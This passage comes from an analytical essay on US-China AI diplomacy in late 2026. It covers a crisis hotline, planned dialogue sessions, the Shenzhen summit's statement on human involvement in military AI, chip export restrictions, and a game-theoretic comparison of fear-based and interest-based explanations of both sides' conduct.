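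A hotline could help in a case like this, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky would call misperception. Washington could ask about the ship, and Beijing could learn what Washington thought it had seen. But a hotline for incidents wouldn't tell either side how fast the other was training its models. The Huxiu commentary makes the same distinction, describing a hotline that deals with crashes but doesn't restrain the competition. It adds that the US trade representative had kept chip controls off the agenda, and that the two sides hadn't agreed on who decides what counts as a serious threat.

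Chinese commentators wanted the November session to work out the details. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, called for a shared classification of risks and for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that failed to report them. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

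Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that Trump's next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The exchange would be useful to both sides however fast they developed AI, and it might later help them agree on what counts as a dangerous model.

It is unclear whether the session took place. Reuters' account of what Bessent said after Shenzhen mentions no separate meeting on AI. On 24 November, in its introduction to Abiri (2026) in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the session as scheduled for that month. If officials did meet, they had announced no limits on AI development by early December.

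### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders and agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that they held hands and hugged briefly but left the disputes over AI chips unresolved. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* reported the same day that Trump had rejected global regulation of AI and Xi had called for cooperation on safety.

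The main result on AI concerned its military use. In an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. This goes further than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. It leaves open which operations are major, and "involved" could describe a person who approves a machine's target list in a few seconds without controlling the decision.

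Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers were already using.

Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had taken steps to restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's H200 with a licence, though Bessent reported few orders.

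Within ten weeks of Amodei's essay, Washington had restricted remote access, one of the things he had asked for, while Trump still opposed slowing American development. The essay may not have caused the new chip rule. But an official in Beijing who had read the plan as an attempt to hold China back would have seen little that autumn to suggest otherwise.

### What each step changed

An expectation matters in these models only if it concerns the rival's pace. By that standard, the steps look like this:

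| Step | Expectations about the rival's pace | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Davos remarks | Little change, since each pause depended on everyone else's | None |
| OpenAI's July breach | Little direct change | Racing looked more dangerous |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Some change among companies, little between governments | None yet |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | Could change if other companies match them | A secret sprint becomes harder |
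| September dialogue and channel | Almost none | Fewer accidental crises, if it works |
| Statement on human control | None | Almost none |
| November chip rule | Probably confirmed Beijing's suspicions | Racing costs Chinese companies more |

The letter is the event most likely to have changed expectations. Before it, a company could reasonably wonder whether anyone senior at its competitors would consider joint limits. But the letter's effect is hard to separate from that of the breach a week earlier, which gave everyone a new reason to want limits, regardless of what they expected from each other.

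The chip rule is the clearest change in payoffs. Its effect on beliefs was probably small because Beijing already expected such treatment. Xinhua reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng had expressed serious concern about recent American economic restrictions in a video call with Bessent on 6 November, and Xi went ahead with the summit. If Beijing had believed in American restraint until then, it would have reacted more sharply. American politics may also have contributed to the rule. Reuters reports that a scandal involving Nvidia had exposed differences within the administration over chip restrictions, though Bessent played these down.

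Some analysts would rate the September agreement more highly than it is rated in the table. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis management could make the relationship's stability more durable (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). He may be right, since the two governments had barely spoken officially about AI safety for two years, and officials who meet regularly may eventually discuss the pace of AI development. But neither government could learn much from the channel until they used it for something awkward, such as reporting an accident at one of their own laboratories.

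### Or was it just interests?

A simpler explanation is that each party followed its own interests, whatever it believed about its rival. The American companies that asked for pacing were among the leaders, and their likely gains included protection from smaller competitors and fewer chips for Chinese ones. Trump wanted to keep a lead that he thought America had. About 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and a record one-third of the country's wealth is in those shares, according to Axios, so any president would hesitate to announce a slowdown. China, as the follower, wanted chips or time to make its own, and gained from being treated as an equal in talks about safety. On this account, the two governments agreed only to things that didn't require either of them to give anything up.

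The payoff table above also fits this account if the United States takes China's place. If a joint slowdown would lower America's payoff by more than 3, perhaps because share prices would fall, America is in a prisoner's dilemma. If it would lower the payoff by more than 4, America prefers the race even to a slowdown that China fully observes, and the game is deadlock.

Interests explain the governments' behaviour well. Trump spoke of preserving American leadership, which is a reason to race whether or not China does, and the timing of the chip rule makes sense if Washington cared more about its lead than about Beijing's trust. Interests explain the companies' behaviour less well, because hundreds of employees who don't set company strategy signed the letter, and a laboratory that cared only about its position would have had little reason to invite outside evaluators before its competitors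 had to do the same.

Interests and fear are also hard to separate, because each side values being ahead more when it fears the other. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against Chinese models, a reason that would be much weaker if those models were no threat. He may have meant it, or he may have been defending a policy the administration wanted anyway.

A better test would be for one government to offer to slow down, at some disadvantage to itself, if the other did the same. If the other government refused an offer that it could verify and that didn't leave it permanently behind, the refusal would strongly support the explanation from interests. None of the agreements reported between July and early December contained such an offer. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs as the main unresolved issue.
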